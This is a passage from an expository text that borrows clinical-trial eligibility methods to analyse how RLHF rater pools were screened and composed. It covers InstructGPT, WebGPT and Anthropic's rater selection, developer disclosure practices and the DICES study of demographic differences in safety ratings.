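If the analyst adds the fitness rule first, the hazard ratio falls from 0.80 to 0.72, a change of −0.08. Adding it after the blood test rule lowers the ratio from 0.82 to 0.75, a change of −0.07. The fitness rule's Shapley value is the average of these two changes, −0.075. The blood test rule changes the ratio by +0.02 when it comes first and by +0.03 when it comes second, so its value is +0.025. The two values add up to −0.05, the difference between applying both rules and neither.

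For a set N of any number of rules, the value of rule i is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|N|-|S|-1)!}{|N|!}\,\big[\mathrm{HR}(S \cup \{i\}) - \mathrm{HR}(S)\big]$$

where S is a combination of the other rules, |S| is the number of rules in it, and HR(S) is the hazard ratio among patients who satisfy them. The fraction is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the rules in S come before rule i. Twenty rules have more than a million combinations, so analysts usually estimate the average from a random sample of orders.

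Trial Pathfinder keeps rules with negative values, because applying them increases the treatment's measured benefit, and drops the others. In the invented trial, it would keep the fitness rule and drop the blood test, raising the number of eligible patients from 450 to 700 and lowering the hazard ratio from 0.75 to 0.72.

### What happened in the lung cancer trials

Across the ten trials, the average number of eligible patients rose from 1,553 to 3,209. The original paper in *Nature* reports that the hazard ratio for death fell by an average of 0.05, so the treatments looked slightly more effective in the larger group. Some later accounts reverse this result. *The role of artificial intelligence in hastening time to recruitment* (Ismail, Al-Zoubi and colleagues, 2023), for example, describes an increase of 0.05, which would mean that the looser rules had reduced the benefit.

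According to Azoulay, the rules that made little difference included thresholds for blood pressure, albumin and two kinds of white blood cell, as well as several exclusions based on earlier treatment. Zou told The Stanford Daily (*New AI model could make clinical trials more inclusive*) that strict laboratory thresholds unintentionally exclude many women and older patients.

The fall in the hazard ratio is weaker evidence than it looks, because the method drops the rules that raised the ratio in these records. Dropping them will tend to lower the ratio in the same records, even though some will have raised it only by chance. The finding that the pool of eligible patients could double without the benefit shrinking is more persuasive.

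Trial Pathfinder treats an entry rule as unnecessary unless it makes the drug look better. This suits a company that wants its trial to succeed, but a rule can make a drug look better by excluding the patients who benefit least. Such rules should most worry anyone who wants to know whether a trial's result applies to everyone.

For preference data, an analyst could replace the hazard ratio with the share of raters who choose answer A and calculate a Shapley value for each hiring rule. Neither a higher nor a lower share is better, so a rule that moved the share by ten points in either direction would need a justification. An obvious rule to check would be a test that admits raters for agreeing with the researchers. A value near zero would mean that the exclusion is harmless for that question.

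This is difficult in practice because it requires judgments from the people the rules exclude. Doctors still treat patients whom trials reject, and clinics record what happens to them. But a data vendor normally collects no further judgments from applicants it rejects, so the developer would have to admit some of them as an experiment.

### Myeloma, asthma and COPD

The method has been less convincing in other diseases. In *Evaluating the robustness of an AI pathfinder application on eligibility criteria*, a study funded by the drug company Sanofi, Jreich, Zhang and colleagues (2024) applied it to nine trials in multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. They recalculated the Shapley values on 1,000 random resamples of the patients to see how much chance affected them, and recommended dropping a rule only if it excluded at least 5% of patients. In the Flatiron records, they dropped an average of two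 rules per trial and gained only 47 patients. A second database supported relaxing rules about HIV, heart problems and lung disease, but the Flatiron data were inconclusive on those rules.

More seriously, most of the emulations failed to reproduce the trials' results. All nine trials had found that the newer treatment delayed disease progression or death, but only three of the nine emulations in the Flatiron records gave a statistically significant result. For CASTOR, the published hazard ratio was 0.39, but the emulation under the trial's own rules gave 1.08, which means no benefit. If an emulation cannot reproduce a known result with the original rules, its estimate with fewer rules deserves little trust. Missing data may be partly responsible, since about 40% of the patients had no recorded score for physical fitness and the researchers counted them as eligible.

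In *Data-driven trial design* (2026), Makgoeng, Gamalo and colleagues, all from Pfizer, applied the method outside cancer. They emulated two trials of the antibody dupilumab, one in asthma and one in chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a progressive lung condition. They compared how often patients' symptoms flared up, rather than using a hazard ratio for death. A rate ratio of 0.77, for example, means 23% fewer flare-ups on dupilumab.

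| | COPD | Asthma |
|---|---|---|
| Rules in the original trial | 47 | 38 |
| Rules the records could reproduce | 29 | 21 |
| Rules kept by the method | 9 | 10 |
| Eligible patients, all reproducible rules | 4,333 | 115,761 |
| Eligible patients, kept rules only | 118,739 | 219,580 |
| Rate ratio in the original trial | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| Rate ratio, all reproducible rules | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| Rate ratio, kept rules only | 0.35 | 0.43 |

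The number of eligible COPD patients grew 27-fold, and by the researchers' measure both groups became more representative in age, sex, race and ethnicity. Makgoeng and colleagues also write that the rate ratios changed by less than 10%, but their COPD ratio fell from 0.51 to 0.35 when they dropped rules. The randomized trial had found a ratio of 0.77, so a drug that prevented 23% of flare-ups in the trial appears to prevent 65% in the records.

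One likely reason is that the records lacked the data needed to apply some of the most important rules, including those based on lung function and on eosinophils, a type of white blood cell. Another is that patients who received dupilumab may have differed from other patients in ways the weighting did not correct for. The researchers calculate that a hidden factor would need a roughly fivefold association with both treatment and flare-ups to account for the whole COPD effect. A weaker association could account for the gap between 0.77 and 0.35.

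### Patients who qualify and still differ

Patients in ordinary care often survive for less time than trial participants and gain less from the same drugs. If relaxing entry rules hardly changes the hazard ratio, as in the lung cancer result, the rules are unlikely to be the main cause. Orcutt, Chen and colleagues (2025) make this argument in *Evaluating generalizability of oncology trial results to real-world patients* and suggest that doctors steer healthier patients into trials regardless of the rules.

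The researchers emulated 11 trials in four common cancers using Flatiron records. They used a machine learning model to predict each patient's risk of death, based on information such as age, weight loss and blood tests, and divided the patients in each emulated trial into thirds by risk. In one of the original trials, adding the drug pembrolizumab to chemotherapy for lung cancer extended median survival by 11.4 months. In the records, the gain was 4.0 months in the low-risk third, 1.4 in the middle third and 0.4 in the high-risk third.

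Applying the trials' full entry rules instead of a few basic ones changed little. The gain in median survival stayed within three months of the earlier estimate in 31 of 33 comparisons. Three months is a loose standard, since high-risk patients gained less than that in seven of the 11 trials to begin with. The emulations produced weaker effects than the trials overall, and only five of the 11 hazard ratios fell within the trials' confidence intervals. Imperfect emulation may therefore explain some of the gap.

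Orcutt and colleagues measured months gained, while Liu and colleagues measured hazard ratios. A drug can have the same hazard ratio in two groups but add more months of life in one. Suppose death rates are constant over time and a drug cuts them by a third in everyone. Median survival then rises by half, from 10 months to 15 for healthier patients and from 4 to 6 for sicker ones. An equal hazard ratio explains only part of the difference in the pembrolizumab example, where median survival rose by about 21% in the low-risk third and by 9% in the high-risk third.

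### Measuring who is missing, and at which step

The participation-to-prevalence ratio measures how well a trial represents a group. It is the group's share of the participants divided by its share of the target population. A ratio of 1 means the shares match, and heart researchers usually accept ratios from 0.8 to 1.2.

*Translating evidence into practice* (Averitt, Weng and colleagues, 2020) gives figures for PROVE-IT, a trial that compared two statins in patients with acute heart disease. The trial enrolled 4,162 people, of whom 910 (22%) were women. At a large New York hospital, women made up 54% of patients with the same condition. Women's share of the trial divided by their share of the hospital's patients is 0.22/0.54, or about 0.4. To reach 0.8 with the same total enrollment, the trial would have needed roughly 1,800 women.

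The ratio is the inverse of the post-stratification weight, so a group with a ratio of 0.4 needs a weight of 1/0.4, or 2.5. It measures only how the group's share of the sample compares with its share of the population, not whether the missing people would have responded differently.

Averitt and colleagues also applied each trial's entry rules to the hospital's patients, so the ratio can be written as the product of two factors. The first is the group's share of eligible patients divided by its share of all patients, which measures the effect of the rules. The second is the group's share of participants divided by its share of eligible patients, which measures the effect of everything else. The figures for women in the four trials they studied are as follows.

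| Trial | Women among patients | Women among eligible patients | Women in the trial | Effect of rules | Everything else | Full ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PROVE-IT (statins) | 54% | 54% | 22% | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| ACCOMPLISH (blood pressure) | 68% | 70% | 39% | 1.04 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| RENAAL (diabetic kidney disease) | 59% | 60% | 37% | 1.01 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Sitagliptin and glimepiride (diabetes) | 64% | 69% | 56% | 1.07 | 0.82 | 0.88 |

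The entry rules didn't reduce the share of women in any of the four trials, so the whole shortfall arose elsewhere. Some of it may come from the comparison with a single New York hospital, which doesn't have the same mix of patients as the many places where the trials recruited. But the same pattern appeared for other characteristics. Participants in the sitagliptin trial had had diabetes for 8.7 years on average, compared with 4.0 years for the hospital's patients. Applying the trial's rules lowered the hospital's average to 3.3 years, further from the trial's figure.

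Researchers in the studies that Kennedy-Martin and colleagues reviewed could mostly only speculate about why some patients don't join trials. They suggested that very ill people are less likely to consent, that some patients fear being assigned a placebo, and that others can't manage the extra travel and appointments. In one study, patients who had joined a depression trial scored higher than other patients on a preference for new experiences. Paid rating work could similarly attract an unusual group, even with no hiring rules. A developer could calculate a separate factor for each step, and see where a group dropped out, by recording the characteristics of everyone who applied, everyone who passed its tests and everyone whose work it kept.

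### What American regulators ask for

Since the late 1990s, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has required sponsors, the companies or institutions responsible for trials, to tabulate participants by age, sex and race, and to present results for those groups when they apply to sell a new drug. In 2020 the agency published guidance encouraging sponsors to loosen their entry rules.

Requirements to plan enrolment in advance are newer and remain unsettled. A law Congress passed in December 2022 requires sponsors of late-stage drug trials to submit a diversity action plan. The plan must set enrolment goals by age group, sex, race and ethnicity, justify them, and explain how the sponsor will meet them. But this applies only to trials that begin enrolling more than 180 days after the FDA publishes its final guidance on the plans.

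The FDA published a draft in June 2024. It removed the draft from its website in January 2025, after President Trump ordered an end to federal diversity programmes, and restored it the following month under a court order. Makgoeng and colleagues, who consulted the document in February 2026, still call it a draft in their June 2026 paper. The law's requirement to submit a plan does not take effect until the FDA issues a final version.

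## InstructGPT: about forty raters, screened for agreement with the researchers

Few developers have published the entry rules for a rater pool. OpenAI published its rules for InstructGPT in 2022, so an outsider can examine them one by one, as Trial Pathfinder does with a trial's rules. The company hired about 40 raters through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a data vendor. Their rankings trained the reward model, and they also carried out the main evaluations of the finished models.

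### Four entry rules

OpenAI expected some prompts to touch on controversial subjects. It wanted raters who would notice harmful answers and who were sensitive to the preferences of different demographic groups, so it tested the candidates. Ouyang and colleagues list four criteria:

1. Flagging sensitive text. The researchers labeled a set of prompts and answers themselves, counting as sensitive anything that could provoke strong negative feelings, including toxic, sexual, violent and political text. They then measured how often each candidate agreed with them.
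2. Ranking answers. Candidates ranked several answers to the same prompt by overall quality, and the researchers compared these rankings with their own.
3. Writing answers to delicate prompts. The researchers graded each answer from 1 to 7 and averaged the grades.
4. Self-assessment. Candidates named the topics or cultural groups for which they felt comfortable identifying sensitive speech.

OpenAI used the fourth criterion as a substitute for choosing raters by demographic traits, which it says it cannot do for legal reasons. It wanted a team that could collectively recognize offensive material about many kinds of people, but a person can feel comfortable judging speech about a group without belonging to it. The legal bar applied only to hiring, so OpenAI could still have asked the raters it hired about their demographic traits and weighted their ratings afterwards.

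The researchers chose the final raters subjectively from anonymized results, with soft cutoffs of 75% agreement on flagging and on ranking, and a score of 6 out of 7 for writing. They don't report how many people applied or how many fell short on each criterion, so outsiders can't tell which criterion most affected who was selected.

The first three criteria all favor candidates whose judgment is close to the researchers' own. Entry rules in drug trials usually concern age, earlier treatment or blood test results. Requiring agreement with the researchers is more like admitting only patients in whom the drug has already worked.

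### Choosing raters by their answers

Outcome-dependent selection means choosing participants by the thing the study is supposed to measure. Suppose that 60% of people hold view A on a disputed question and 40% hold view B, with the same split in every demographic group. The researchers hold view A, and their screening test passes 80% of the candidates who share it and 20% of those who don't.

| | View A | View B | Total |
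|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Candidates who pass | 48 | 8 | 56 |
| Share of the rater pool | 86% | 14% | 100% |

An audit of the pool's demographics would find nothing wrong. The test passes 56% of every group, so each group's share of the pool equals its share of the population, and every participation-to-prevalence ratio is 1. Post-stratification therefore gives everyone the same weight and leaves the estimated share holding view A at 86%. An outcome model fitted to the pool predicts 86% for every group, so it gives the same estimate, as does the doubly robust combination of the two methods. All three methods assume that people with the same measured characteristics choose alike whether or not they are in the sample. That assumption fails here, because 86% of the people in the pool hold view A, compared with 27% (12 of 44) of those who failed the test.

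The odds that a candidate holds view A are 60 to 40, or 1.5. The test multiplies these odds by the ratio of the two pass rates, 80/20 = 4, which gives odds of 6, so 86% of those who pass hold view A. With the same test, a view held by 20% of the public would be held by half the raters, since odds of 0.25 times 4 are 1. Any view that the researchers share and that more than a fifth of the public holds would become the majority view among raters.

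A developer that kept every candidate's test results could undo this by weighting each rater by the inverse of the pass rate for their view. The 48 raters with view A would then count as 48/0.8 = 60 people, and the 8 with view B as 8/0.2 = 40. The effective sample size would fall from 56 to about 36, a tolerable loss. Weighting would not work if the test had passed nobody with view B.

These pass rates are invented, and a real test would rarely depend on a single question. But the example shows why demographic data, though useful, can't reveal the effect of a rule like OpenAI's.

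### Why a developer would want agreement

OpenAI wanted raters who agreed with its researchers because, in an earlier project on training language models from human feedback, raters had thought summaries were good when the researchers thought they were fairly poor. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, tried to avoid repeating this. Their raters first completed paid training on a shared set of summaries, and for some comparisons they learned immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. OpenAI kept those who met a minimum standard for speed and agreement, and later dismissed the weakest performers. On one set of comparisons, the raters agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, while the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time.

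Screening raters for agreement with the researchers seems reasonable for a project whose stated goal was a model that wrote the best possible summaries in the researchers' own judgment. The project used raters because the researchers could not make enough comparisons themselves. In drug-trial terms, the researchers were the target population, so a rater who kept disagreeing with them was a poor measuring instrument.

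Much of the rating work for InstructGPT depended little on the rater's values, such as checking whether an answer invented facts or ignored a request for two paragraphs. A developer is entitled to exclude raters who can't spot these errors or don't check for them. It is also entitled to set and enforce a standard, such as that a customer assistant should never insult anyone. The case for excluding raters who disagree is weaker when the question is whether a political remark is offensive, because the developer may need to know about that disagreement.

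An agreement score can't distinguish careless raters from careful raters who have different values. In a hypothetical test of 100 comparisons, 30 divide people according to their values. A careful candidate who shares the researchers' values agrees with them on 90% of both kinds of comparison and scores 90. An equally careful candidate with the opposite values agrees with them on 63 of the other 70 comparisons but only 3 of the 30 that depend on values, and scores 66. A third candidate shares the researchers' values but guesses on half the comparisons, and scores 70. With a cutoff of 75, the second and third candidates both fail, and the one who guesses comes closer to passing.

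Repeating some items would distinguish the careful dissenter from the guesser, because the dissenter would give the same answer twice about 82% of the time and the guesser about 58%. A developer could also screen raters only on questions that have a correct answer.

Some evidence suggests that strict filtering of raters gains little. When Stiennon and colleagues left out the raters who agreed with them least, the reward model did not improve. They had already dismissed their worst performers, so this result applies only to the raters who remained. Using the majority choice of three raters rather than one rater's choice raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77% without excluding anybody. However, this takes three times as many judgments, and OpenAI usually collected one per comparison.

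The same researchers acknowledged that where people disagree about how a model should behave, researchers' labels are probably not an appropriate gold standard, and they wrote that developers should hire raters from the groups the technology affects. Four of the nine later worked on InstructGPT, whose screening test used the researchers' own labels of toxic and political text as the standard.

### Raters who never took the test

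OpenAI also hired a second group of raters from the same vendors without screening them, and did not train on their judgments. This is the closest the paper comes to readmitting the people whom a trial's eligibility rules exclude. The second group preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of GPT-3, the model it was built from, about as often as the screened raters did.

The unscreened raters also agreed with each other more often, 77% of the time compared with 73% for the screened raters. If the test had removed much honest disagreement, we might expect the screened raters to agree more. So the screening probably had a much milder effect than in the 80-to-20 example, at least on the average prompt.

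An average over all prompts could hide the effect of screening on those that ask for opinions or moral judgments, though. OpenAI classified 11.2% of the test prompts as asking for opinionated content and 0.8% as asking for a moral judgment. If screening shifted the raters' choices by 26 points on every moral-judgment prompt, as it did in the example, the overall preference rate would move by 0.2 points. Even a 26-point shift on all the opinionated prompts would move it by about 3 points, no more than the margin of error on OpenAI's main comparison (85%, plus or minus 3). Ouyang and colleagues call the experiment preliminary and say that more work is needed on inputs where people disagree. The experiment also tests only the screening, since anyone who would never have signed up with Upwork or Scale AI is missing from both groups.

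For a second check, the researchers divided the raters who supplied the training data into five groups, trained reward models on four of them, and tested the models on the fifth. The models predicted the choices of raters in the training groups 72.4% of the time and those of raters in the fifth group 69.6% of the time. The difference is small, but all of these raters had passed the same screening test.

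The researchers influenced the answers by instructing raters as well as by selecting them. They wrote the instructions, revised them during the project and settled difficult cases in a shared chat room. While collecting training data, they told raters to put helpfulness to the user ahead of truthfulness and harmlessness, but they reversed that order for the final evaluations. A rater who shared none of the researchers' views could still have produced much the same data by following instructions, and the published records don't separate the effects of selection and instruction.

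### Nineteen answers to a survey

OpenAI sent its raters a voluntary, anonymous survey, and 19 replied. By nationality, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, with seven other countries at about 5% each. These percentages fit 18 answers, from four Filipinos, four Bangladeshis, three Americans and one person from each of the other countries. Fourteen of the 19 were under 35, which the paper rounds to 75%, and nobody was 65 or older. Seventeen had a university degree.

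The raters came from at least ten countries, and Americans were a minority of those who answered the survey. But the responses are not enough to describe the whole team. About 21 people didn't reply, so the share of raters under 35 could be anywhere from 35%, if all of them were 35 or older, to 88%, if all of them were younger. Four Filipino respondents are also too few to show how Filipino raters as a group differed from the rest.

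The survey would have two other limits even if everyone had replied. It counted each person once, however many comparisons they had made. It was also anonymous, so nobody can link the answers to the preference records and apply the post-stratification that worked for the young rater pool.

A larger survey would also have needed better ethnicity categories. Ten of the 19 respondents described themselves as Southeast Asian, but the published list has no South Asian option, so some of the Bangladeshi raters may have picked the closest match. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025), a review of how developers document this kind of training, gives the same figure as the share of raters based in Southeast Asia. OpenAI wrote that its raters mostly lived in the United States or Southeast Asia, but its survey table has no figures for residence.

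### Three other early pools

OpenAI's summarization raters came from Upwork and two data vendors. Of the 21 who answered a similar survey, about 45% were American and 30% Filipino, and none was 60 or older.

OpenAI used 56 contractors for WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that searched the web and cited what it found. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) describes a paid trial of a few hours, after which the researchers checked the work by hand. The only background it reports is that the contractors were generally highly educated. Five of them supplied about half of the data.

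The formula for effective sample size shows how much this concentration matters when each rater is weighted by the number of judgments they supplied. Suppose the five top contractors shared their half equally and the other 51 shared the rest equally, which is the most even split consistent with the reported figures. The 56 contractors would then be equivalent to about 18 who contributed equal amounts, which is the upper limit on the pool's effective size for questions on which raters differ.

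Nakano and colleagues worried that their detailed criteria might not match what ordinary readers want, so for one evaluation they hired new contractors and gave them only brief instructions. These contractors preferred WebGPT's answers to the most popular Reddit answers 69% of the time. The researchers still trusted the comparisons made under detailed instructions more, partly because those were more consistent and easier to interpret.

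Anthropic chose its raters more loosely. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) began with American workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. They identified the roughly 20 people who had produced about 80% of the data and judged them by how sophisticated and varied their conversations with the model were. They guessed that people who wrote well would also judge well, and did not filter anyone by agreement. They mostly let the raters decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, hoping to get more diverse data. They later hired more people through Upwork in much the same way.

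| | Summaries, 2020 | WebGPT, 2021 | InstructGPT, 2022 | Anthropic, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main test for entry | Speed and agreement | Paid trial, checked by hand | Agreement, writing and self-assessment | Quality of writing |
| Agreement with researchers | 77% | 74% | Cutoff of 75% | About 63% |
| Agreement between raters | 72% | 73% | 73% | Not reported |
| People in published demographics | 21 | None | 19 | 115 and 28 |

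The tasks differed, so the agreement rates are only roughly comparable. Bai and colleagues describe their own agreement rate, 63%, as poor. The percentage alone can't show whether the disagreement reflects careless work, looser instructions or real differences of opinion.

Anthropic did not test raters for agreement, but its pool was still unrepresentative. It published demographics for 115 general workers and for 28 in the select group it continued to work with. People aged 45 or over made up 39% of the general workers (45 of 115) and 11% of the select group (3 of 28). The second share is about 0.27 times the first, a larger proportional drop than women had at any stage of the four drug trials that Averitt and colleagues examined. The selection rule did not mention age. With only 28 people in the select group, the ratio is imprecise, but a gap of this size is unlikely to be due to chance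 alone.

One of the 115 general workers (0.9%) chose "Hispanic, Latino, or Spanish", while the 2020 census put the Hispanic share of the American population at about 19%. That gives a participation-to-prevalence ratio of 0.05. But Anthropic's list appears to have allowed only one choice, whereas the census has separate questions for Hispanic origin and race. Some Hispanic workers may have chosen "White", so the true ratio could be higher.

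Anthropic also tried workers from outside the United States and found the quality of their data considerably lower, though Bai and colleagues say they relied on spot checks and did not study this systematically. A trial sponsor who excluded most of the world on the basis of spot checks would have to defend the decision to a regulator.

Anthropic released about 160,000 of these comparisons, and Chalkidis notes that Meta mixed them with its own data to train the reward models for Llama 2. A later case, on reward models and written principles, covers whether any skew in the early rater pools survives in finished models.

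### What developers have disclosed since

Chalkidis examined the public documentation for six model families: OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Gemma, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. The documents run from InstructGPT to GPT-5 in August 2025. He checked how fully each family's documentation answered ten questions, including how the developer hired, selected and prepared its raters. He graded each answer from 0 for no information to 4 for a complete account.

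Most of the useful information came from papers published in 2022 and 2023. On the hiring of raters, he found the following.

| Model family | Early documents | Later documents |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | Screening rules, instructions and a survey | Nothing further from GPT-4 onward |
| Claude | Selection method and demographics | A general paragraph about data-work platforms |
| Gemini | Diversity considered for "certain" data projects | Nothing further |
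| Llama | Llama 2's tests for people who wrote model answers | Nothing further |
| Gemma | Nothing | Nothing |
| Qwen | Nothing | Nothing |

Meta's tests for Llama 2 resembled OpenAI's and measured, among other things, how well a candidate's answers matched Meta's guidelines on sensitive topics. Chalkidis could not tell whether the people who compared answers also had to pass these tests. Meta did not report how many raters it used or their demographics.

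Chalkidis accepts that commercial secrecy may be part of the explanation, but he gives more weight to three other reasons. Developers now devote their reports to reasoning, images and software agents. They may have changed little in how they collect human feedback and so have nothing new to report. They also rely increasingly on feedback and training examples written by other models. Meta and Alibaba acknowledge that most of their data for this stage of training is synthetic. If human judgments now count for less, a company has less reason to describe the people who make them. But the later GPT and Claude documents don't make clear how much human feedback the developers used, so outsiders can't tell whether that excuse applies.

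The survey is one person's reading, and a low grade shows only that a company published little. OpenAI may have records on every candidate it has tested.

Anthropic's later documents contain little that an auditor could use, and less about its raters than the company disclosed in 2022. According to the 2024 document for Claude 3, outside workers choose between answers, evaluate them and try to provoke unsafe ones. Chalkidis found a similar statement for Claude 4 in May 2025, and no demographics in either document.

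A useful disclosure could be short and need not identify anyone. It would give how many people applied and how many passed, the share of judgments that came from the busiest raters, and the pass rates for candidates who gave each answer to the disputed test questions. An auditor would need those pass rates to work back from the 86% in the example to 60%.

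## DICES: whether a rater's background changes safety judgments

OpenAI's anonymous survey couldn't show whether its younger raters or its Filipino raters judged answers differently from the others. Finding out requires many raters whose backgrounds are recorded and who all judge the same material. Google released such a dataset, DICES (Diversity in Conversational AI Evaluation for Safety), in 2023. Its raters judged whether a single answer was safe, not which of two answers they preferred, so the results are most relevant to safety training.

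### What Google collected

For *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) took two samples from 8,000 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. They asked raters to judge the chatbot's last reply in each sampled conversation.

| | DICES-990 | DICES-350 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 990 | 350 |
| Raters | 173 (93 in India, 80 in the US) | 123 (all in the US) |
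| Ratings per conversation | 60–70 | 123 |
| Traits used in recruiting | Country, gender | Ethnicity, gender, age |
| Safety questions | 24 | 16 |

Most rating tasks use three to five raters per conversation, which is too few to compare groups. In DICES-350, every rater judged every conversation, so differences between groups can't come from seeing different conversations. Raters answered questions about harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, politics and breaches of policy, and a "yes" to any question made the verdict unsafe. About 60% of the verdicts were safe, 33% were unsafe, and the rest were unsure.

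Google removed 19 of the 123 raters for poor work, such as answering suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) reports that the team also looked for raters who disagreed with the others unusually often, then checked each suspect's answers by hand. The team removed 14 of the 61 men but only 5 of the 62 women, and 6 of the 29 Black raters but none of the 22 Latine (Latino or Latina) raters. Like an entry rule, a quality check determines whose judgments are included, and this one may have excluded some raters who honestly disagreed as well as careless ones.

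### How far apart the groups were

In one conversation, a user suggests looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully promises to wait. Of the 104 remaining raters, 61 judged this unsafe and 35 judged it safe. Black raters judged it unsafe more often (16 of 23, or 70%) than White raters did (9 of 25, or 36%). Homan and colleagues suggest that the history of racial violence against Black Americans explains the gap.

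Some gaps of this size will also arise by chance among 350 conversations. With about two dozen people in each group, a conversation that divides everyone evenly will show a gap of 34 points or more roughly one time in fifty. In *GRASP*, Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023) avoid this problem by analyzing all the conversations together. They divide the agreement among a group's members by the agreement between its members and everyone else. If the first is 0.30 and the second is 0.25, the index is 1.2, which means the members agree more with each other than with other raters. They then shuffle the demographic profiles among the raters many times, leaving the judgments unchanged, and count how often the shuffled data produce an index at least as high. In DICES-350 and in a collection of social media posts, some groups stood out on certain tasks.

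Homan and colleagues combined both DICES samples in one statistical model to estimate how large the differences are. The model accounts for some conversations seeming riskier than others and some raters being stricter than others, then estimates how much each demographic trait changes the chance that a rater judges a conversation unsafe. The table applies their estimates to a conversation that a White rater would have a 33% chance of judging unsafe, with other traits held equal.

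| Rater's ethnicity | Chance of judging it unsafe | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| White | 33% | (reference) |
| Black | 38% | 25–54% |
| Latine | 42% | 29–57% |
| East Asian | 14% | 7–24% |
| South Asian | 75% | 63–85% |
| Indigenous | 65% | 41–84% |

The paper labels its estimates odds ratios, but they come from a probit model, and reading them as odds ratios would understate these gaps. The Indigenous figure is based on ten people. On the same scale, if a man had a 33% chance of judging a conversation unsafe, a woman would have a 41% chance, though the interval just includes no difference. If a Gen Z rater had a 33% chance, a rater from Generation X or older would have about a 16% chance. Yet in the lynching example, 67% of the older raters saw a problem, compared with 55% of Gen Z raters, so a clear average difference can reverse on a particular conversation.

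Combinations of traits also matter. In a version of the model that lets ethnicity interact with other traits, the 33% for White men compares with 42% for White women. The gender gap is reversed among East Asian raters, at 28% for men and 14% for women, and wider among South Asian raters, at 42% for men and 69% for women. The East Asian reversal is statistically clear, but the wider South Asian gap could be due to chance. An audit that compared only men with women would average these patterns and show a modest difference.

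Differences between countries are harder to establish. Google recruited raters in both India and the United States, but Homan and colleagues left country out of their models. South Asian ethnicity is an imperfect substitute, because 44 raters gave no ethnicity. In the first round of collection, which included raters in India, the model's estimated chance of an unsafe verdict was 11% for South Asian raters and 7% for White raters. In the third round, which used more provocative conversations and only American raters, the figures were 63% and 13%. The more provocative conversations may have widened the gap, but the raters were also different, and at most 21 of those in the third round were Asian of any background.

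### Dividing the variance between group, person and occasion

Researchers often ask what share of the variation in judgments a trait explains. That share can be tiny even when the trait determines which side has a majority.

Suppose two equally large groups judge one conversation. Some people are inclined to think it unsafe and say so on 90% of occasions, while the others say so on only 10%. In the first group, 56.25% of people are of the inclined kind, so 55% of the group's verdicts are "unsafe". In the second group, 43.75% are, and the figure is 45%. Count an unsafe verdict as 1 and a safe one as 0. The variance of all the verdicts is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and it divides into three parts:

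$$\mathrm{Var}(y) = \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}(\bar p_g)}_{\text{group}} + \underbrace{E[\mathrm{Var}(p_i \mid g)]}_{\text{person}} + \underbrace{E[p_i(1-p_i)]}_{\text{occasion}}$$

Here p_i is how often person i would say "unsafe" if asked repeatedly, and p̄_g is the average of this figure in group g.

| Source | Calculation | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group | 0.05² | 0.0025 | 1% |
| Person, within a group | 0.5625 × 0.4375 × 0.8² | 0.1575 | 63% |
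| Occasion | 0.9 × 0.1 | 0.0900 | 36% |

Suppose 55% of one group of raters and 45% of an equally large second group judge a conversation unsafe. Group membership explains 1% of the variance in their judgments. But a pool with 80% of its raters from the first group would judge the conversation unsafe by 53% to 47%, and a population with the opposite mix would judge it safe by the same margin.

A gap between groups can explain little of the variance in ratings and still bias the result, because its share of the variance grows with the square of the gap, while the error from a skewed pool grows in proportion to the gap. When raters split evenly on a question, a 10-point gap accounts for about 1% of the variance and a 20-point gap for 4%. The 34-point gap in the lynching example would account for about 12% if the two groups were equally large. Using 1,000 independent raters reduces the standard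 error from differences between people and occasions to about 1.6 points, but it does not reduce the 6-point difference between the pool and the population.

The published estimates for DICES imply that about 32% of the variation in safety ratings lies between conversations and 28% between raters, some of whom are stricter overall. The other 40% is specific to one rater judging one conversation. It could reflect a firm opinion or a momentary impulse, and the data can't separate the two because the study didn't ask raters to judge any conversation twice.

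Homan and colleagues estimate that demographic traits and the round of data collection together account for 28% of the variation. Adding them to the model raised the total variation explained only from 59% to 60%, because the simpler model already included a separate term for each rater. Raters with the same recorded traits still differed widely.

### Group averages and individual people

*The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues, 2023) tested whether knowing a rater's background helps predict that person's judgments. It used 111,780 labels from 5,002 American raters, who marked social media comments as toxic or not. The basic model learned from each rater's own labels. A second version added a component for the rater's demographic group, defined by gender, age, education or sexual orientation. A third had the same components but assigned raters to groups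 at random.

The group information produced no statistically significant improvement. For men, the F1 score, a measure of accuracy out of 100, was 68.0 without group information, 67.7 with it and 67.6 with random groups. The researchers relate this to the ecological fallacy, the mistake of inferring something about an individual from a group average. If White raters are on average more likely to mark African American English as toxic, it doesn't follow that any particular White rater will.

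The warning against treating a rater as a spokesperson for a demographic group is a good one, but it is weaker as evidence that a pool's composition doesn't matter. The basic model had about 22 labels from each rater, so it could already learn whether that person was strict or lenient, whereas an auditor has no labels from the people missing from a pool. Orlikowski and colleagues also didn't test whether group information improves predictions of the majority verdict, and they note that they considered one trait at a time and used a broad definition of toxicity.

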